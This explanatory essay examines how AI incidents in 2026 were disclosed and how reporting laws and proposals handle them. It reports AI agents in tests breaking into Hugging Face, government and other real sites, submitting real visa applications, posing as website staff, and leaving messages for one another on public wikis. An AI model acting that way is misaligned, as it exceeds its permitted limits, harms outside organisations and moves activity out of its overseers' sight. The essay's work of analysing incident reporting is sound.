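On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, announced that an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) had broken into part of its network. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it did not know whose model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had broken in during an internal test of their hacking skills.

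Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, then searched the records of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The tests used an environment run by Irregular, which tests models for several developers. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without access to the internet, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to it.

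The organisations' own statements give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI notices unusual activity and links it to the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic starts its search, stops its hacking tests and finds three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the affected organisations, though it can't reach one of them |
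| 28 July | The UK's AI Security Institute detects models going out of bounds in its own tests |
| 29 July | Irregular tells OpenAI about a related incident involving OpenAI's models |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its findings |
| 4 August | OpenAI and the UK institute publish theirs |

Anthropic says it began the search in response to OpenAI's announcement. A company's account of its own motives is not strong evidence, but the timing and subject of the search support it. Anthropic began two days after the announcement and looked for the same problem, which was models reaching the internet from tests that should have been sealed off.

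OpenAI's announcement seems to have mattered more than Hugging Face's. People who read on 16 July that an unknown AI agent had attacked a company had a reason to strengthen their defences, but other developers had no clear reason to check their own tests until OpenAI named its test as the cause.

Anthropic might have found the incidents eventually, but probably not soon. The earliest of the three dated from April, and Anthropic and Irregular had not noticed anything, nor had the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach. Such incidents are hard to spot because the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks anyway. They were also rare, involving only 6 of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed.

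After hearing from Anthropic, Irregular reviewed its logs and found that an OpenAI model had also attacked a real website. In both companies' tests, Irregular had given a fictional target a name that turned out to belong to a real site. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the later announcements about its tests all concern the same underlying problem. Anyone counting headlines would therefore count one mistake at least twice.

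The UK institute's discovery was probably not part of this chain. OpenAI (2026) says in its 4 August statement that the institute's security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers during tests that had started on 25 July. The institute, UK AISI, counted 19 out-of-bounds actions in 10 of its 122 test runs. It found them through an alert about current tests, not by searching old records, so it would probably have found them even if OpenAI had published nothing.

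The institute started those tests four days after OpenAI's announcement. It deliberately gave the agents internet access, without explicit instructions on how they could use it. The lesson from OpenAI's incident was not obvious, because OpenAI's models had escaped from an environment meant to be closed, whereas the institute wanted an open one so that the test would resemble a real attack.

A disclosure can also go unnoticed. In the CircleID comment, Flores cites ROME, an agent that got past its limits while Alibaba was training it. The team reported the episode as an anecdote in a long technical paper, and the press missed it for months. It set off no comparable round of searches. OpenAI's announcement, by contrast, was about a named victim and made news at once.

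### How far did the lesson spread?

Anthropic had taken the fourth of the five steps, a change in conduct, within two days. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes further changes a month later. But according to SecurityWeek, Anthropic's first search missed a batch of records, which the company found later while gathering material for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. The batch included records of a fourth break-in, from January.

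A failure in another kind of test shows more clearly how narrowly a company can apply a lesson. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a model that Anthropic had asked to fill in a practice copy of a US visa application. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and used it to submit 20 incomplete applications, some in May and some in August. The department processed none of them.

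By August, Anthropic knew that its models could mistake the real world for a test, but the search it described in July had covered only hacking tests. Filling in a form doesn't resemble hacking, but in both cases a model that was supposed to stay in a practice environment acted on a real system.

None of this shows whether such incidents have become rarer, because companies are also searching harder than before.

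### When outsiders find out first

OpenAI was less open about a related episode. Its agents had been leaving messages for one another on several public websites, including a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. Outside researchers found about 17,000 posts there and published a report on 4 September, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known for weeks, according to Hennis's *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (2026).

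OpenAI may have handled the two cases differently because the chance of discovery differed. By 21 July Hugging Face had published its own account and called in forensic specialists, so OpenAI could hardly have expected to keep its part secret. But nobody had publicly connected OpenAI to the wiki. A simpler explanation is that its staff were busy with the break-in, which is when Reuters says they kept quiet about the wiki. OpenAI blamed the lack of a standard. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes the company as saying it was "past time" to define one, and OpenAI promised a framework within weeks.

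Anthropic's July disclosure fits the theory less well, because the organisations Anthropic contacted had not noticed the break-ins. Once it told them, though, several outsiders knew. Anthropic also had something to gain from comparison with a competitor, because looking more careful than a rival can offset some of the harm a disclosure does to a company. Its post ends with a list of ways in which its incidents differed from OpenAI's, mostly to Anthropic's advantage.

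The publicity also led people outside the AI companies to look for similar incidents. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, checked its sites and found unauthorised edits by OpenAI agents, according to a statement quoted by Willison (2026). Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, traced agent activity back to at least 6 March, two months before any previously reported incident, and linked at least some of it to OpenAI's agents. The agents had tried to hack three providers of public data, including an Australian government site. The next day, Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* that Australia had disclosed an intrusion by an OpenAI agent into non-public government information.

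The clearest case in which both the tester and the target published accounts involves Trajectory Labs, a small firm that tests AI agents, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. In October, Trajectory Labs gave some agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on Epoch AI's live website, where they tried to break in and posed as Epoch staff. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that the agents reached no private data. The AI Incident Database entry adds that agents got back to the live site during a later, unapproved test.

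Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, praises both organisations for publishing their accounts on the same day, although no regulator required it. Trajectory's account included its own lapse in oversight while a manager was on medical leave. Neely thinks each organisation was careful because it knew the other would publish. He admits that two reports are weak evidence and that both organisations had reputations to protect.

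Epoch proposed that firms testing AI should, at a minimum, get the informed consent of those affected before a test, monitor it actively, and report fully afterwards. Consent would not have helped Hugging Face, because nobody at OpenAI meant to involve it. Monitoring might have helped, since OpenAI estimates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

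### What can a reader do with these accounts?

The 2026 accounts are much more useful than the official responses in the AI Incident Database. Anthropic names measures that could have prevented its incidents, including checking every route to the internet before a test and monitoring the test live. Other developers could adopt both. Irregular now wants to check its fictional company names before every run, because someone may have registered a matching website since the last one.

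According to OpenAI's August account, an internal team saw in late May that agents were leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. When the company opened a security incident on 5 July, the people leading the response did not know about the message board or what it meant. The warning had not reached them even though they worked at the same company, much as United's warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

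Outsiders can check only some of this. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behavior without payment, though METR accepted free use of OpenAI's models. According to METR (2026), OpenAI limited the review to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excludes the missed warning in May. The review also did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes, so it is better evidence of what the models did than of how well the company responded.

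Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords, and to check the recent activity on their accounts. The commercial AI models it first used to analyse the attack had refused to help because their safety filters couldn't tell a defender from an attacker, so it also advised security teams to have a capable model ready on their own computers before an attack. One reader asked in the comments whether a much smaller model would do, which suggests they were trying to apply the advice to their own situation.

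An ordinary chatbot user can learn less from the July break-in, because it involved models that OpenAI was running without the protections it gives to customers. In a later test, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's normal setup could cut the models' tendency to attack the systems around them by a factor of more than 100. Someone who stopped asking ChatGPT for recipes because of the break-in would be overgeneralising. Reports of the break-in also don't cover drug doses, so reading them would not make the man with the bad back any safer.

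### What the law makes public

Most disclosure rules require companies to report failures to a government. Officials may learn from these reports, but other developers and the public benefit only if someone shares the lessons.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The state's public-records law doesn't apply to these reports. From 2027 the office must produce a yearly summary that combines incidents and leaves out names. California officials said the Hugging Face break-in fell below the reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. The law counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or is injured.

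In the EU, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must already report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Hennis notes that similar duties for organisations using many high-risk AI systems won't apply until December 2027. By his reading, the wiki episode was not a serious incident, since nobody was hurt and nothing important stopped working. The code of practice OpenAI signed doesn't clearly cover it either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

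OpenAI reported the wiki episode anyway. The European Commission confirmed receiving a report about it but wouldn't say when, according to Fortune (2026), so officials may have known about the episode before the public did. GovAI points out that the EU's rules require neither an independent investigation nor the routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also sets up an office to monitor incidents and enforce the law, as Matias and Zhang (2026) explain in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*.

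The federal government started later but moved quickly. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications in October, the White House's AI task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Within days it put an official in charge of designing a process. Three federal agencies then published voluntary guidance that covers near misses as well as incidents, and opened channels for companies to share information about both. That information goes to the agencies, not to the public. Hoefer described the system in early November, while the government was still building it.

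Demanding immediate disclosure doesn't reveal failures that the company hasn't noticed. In July, an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained about the delay, but nearly all of it came before Anthropic knew. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* makes the same point about the EU's rules, which impose no duties until the company finds out. A company that never searches its logs therefore saves the cost of searching and has nothing to report.

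### Who should report, and to whom?

To close several of these gaps, GovAI's brief recommends that governments require reports of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use. Developers would have to preserve specified records, which would make it harder for them to benefit from not knowing about incidents. Independent investigators would examine serious cases, and regulators would check that the company had made the fixes it promised and that the lessons had reached the rest of the industry.

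The brief also calls for more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something. For several days in July, Hugging Face knew almost everything about the attack except who was behind it. It found out because OpenAI's staff made the connection. If they had missed it, other developers might still think the attacker was a criminal.

The Linux Foundation, which supports shared software projects, has proposed an industry-run Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Participating organisations would report AI security failures to one another. Governments and standards bodies could observe but would have no control. According to Accascina's article, the proposal appeared a week after the alliance behind it formed, far faster than a legislature could act. But SAFE has no equivalent of NASA, which receives pilots' reports and has no commercial stake in the result. Accascina also worries that members will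 learn from the reports while everyone else keeps making the same mistakes.

Matias and Zhang worry about failures that no large developer would see. Laws such as New York's apply to models that took a lot of money and computing power to train. But in June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that freely available models, running on ordinary local machines, could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Matias and Zhang want the rules to consider how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it controls. They also want reports from every company in the supply chain, because the developer of an open model can't see what others do with it.

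Suppose the chatbot in the painkiller case came from a small health company that had built it on a free model. The model's developer would never see the conversation, and the health company would be too small for the New York law to cover. A pharmacist who wanted to report the dose might have nobody to send the report to. Matias and Zhang's proposal to make reporting easier could help more here than another deadline for large developers. It would also produce many more reports, and hospitals have already received reports that nobody had time to read.

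### Confidential reports, public lessons

Accascina argues that reports should be confidential and their lessons public, which would give companies some protection in return for candour. A frank report can set out what failed, what the engineers knew and when. Hoefer observes that these details would help another developer prevent the next incident, but would help a plaintiff or prosecutor just as much. GovAI suggests piloting a "safe harbour" to protect companies that report early and honestly.

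One objection to protecting failure reports is that a company could use the protection to escape responsibility. If an AI agent destroys a small firm's records, the firm's owner will want compensation, even if the report helps the rest of the industry. One answer is to keep the report out of the lawsuit but let the owner sue using other evidence, such as the company's logs and the damage to the firm's computers. American aviation makes a similar distinction.

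That reply works only if the logs survive and a court can obtain them. GovAI's proposal on preserving records is important because without it, the report might be the only evidence.

Governments could also make it more expensive to hide failures, instead of reducing the cost of disclosing them. In the invented example, a company disclosed once the chance of discovery was above 40 per cent. Cutting the cost of disclosure from $10 million to $5 million would lower that threshold to 20 per cent. Raising the cost of being found out from $25 million to $50 million would have the same effect without giving anyone immunity. But a heavy penalty for hiding a known failure gives companies another reason not to look for failures, unless the law also requires them to look.

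Confidentiality is harder to provide for AI companies than for pilots. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among many thousands, but only a handful of companies build the leading models. Readers could easily identify the company behind a notice that "a large developer's agents broke into a platform for sharing models." An intermediary could wait until it had several similar cases and describe what they had in common, but the warning would come later.

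The other main objection is that published details may teach attackers. This is a real risk until the weakness is fixed, and companies already take some precautions. OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's maker before describing the incident in full. Anthropic promised to publish one lightly redacted transcript but held back the others to protect the organisations its models had attacked. Irregular wants testers and developers to agree in advance on how to share such transcripts.

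The July searches suggest that a public report can be useful even if it leaves out the dangerous details. OpenAI's models had exploited a previously unknown flaw, but Anthropic's had used a connection that somebody had left open by mistake, so technical details of OpenAI's break-in would not have helped Anthropic find its own incidents. Anthropic needed to know only that models under test had reached the internet and attacked a real company, which gave it a reason to search its own records for similar incidents.

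Some readers do need more, such as technical traces that a company can use to check whether a particular agent has been in its network. Anthropic gave such traces privately to the operators of a software registry that one of its models had misused. It is harder to settle who should decide what to withhold, since a company can easily describe an embarrassing fact as dangerous. Accascina would let the company correct errors and point out specific risks, but would have someone else decide what to withhold, record the reasons and set a date for the secrecy to end.
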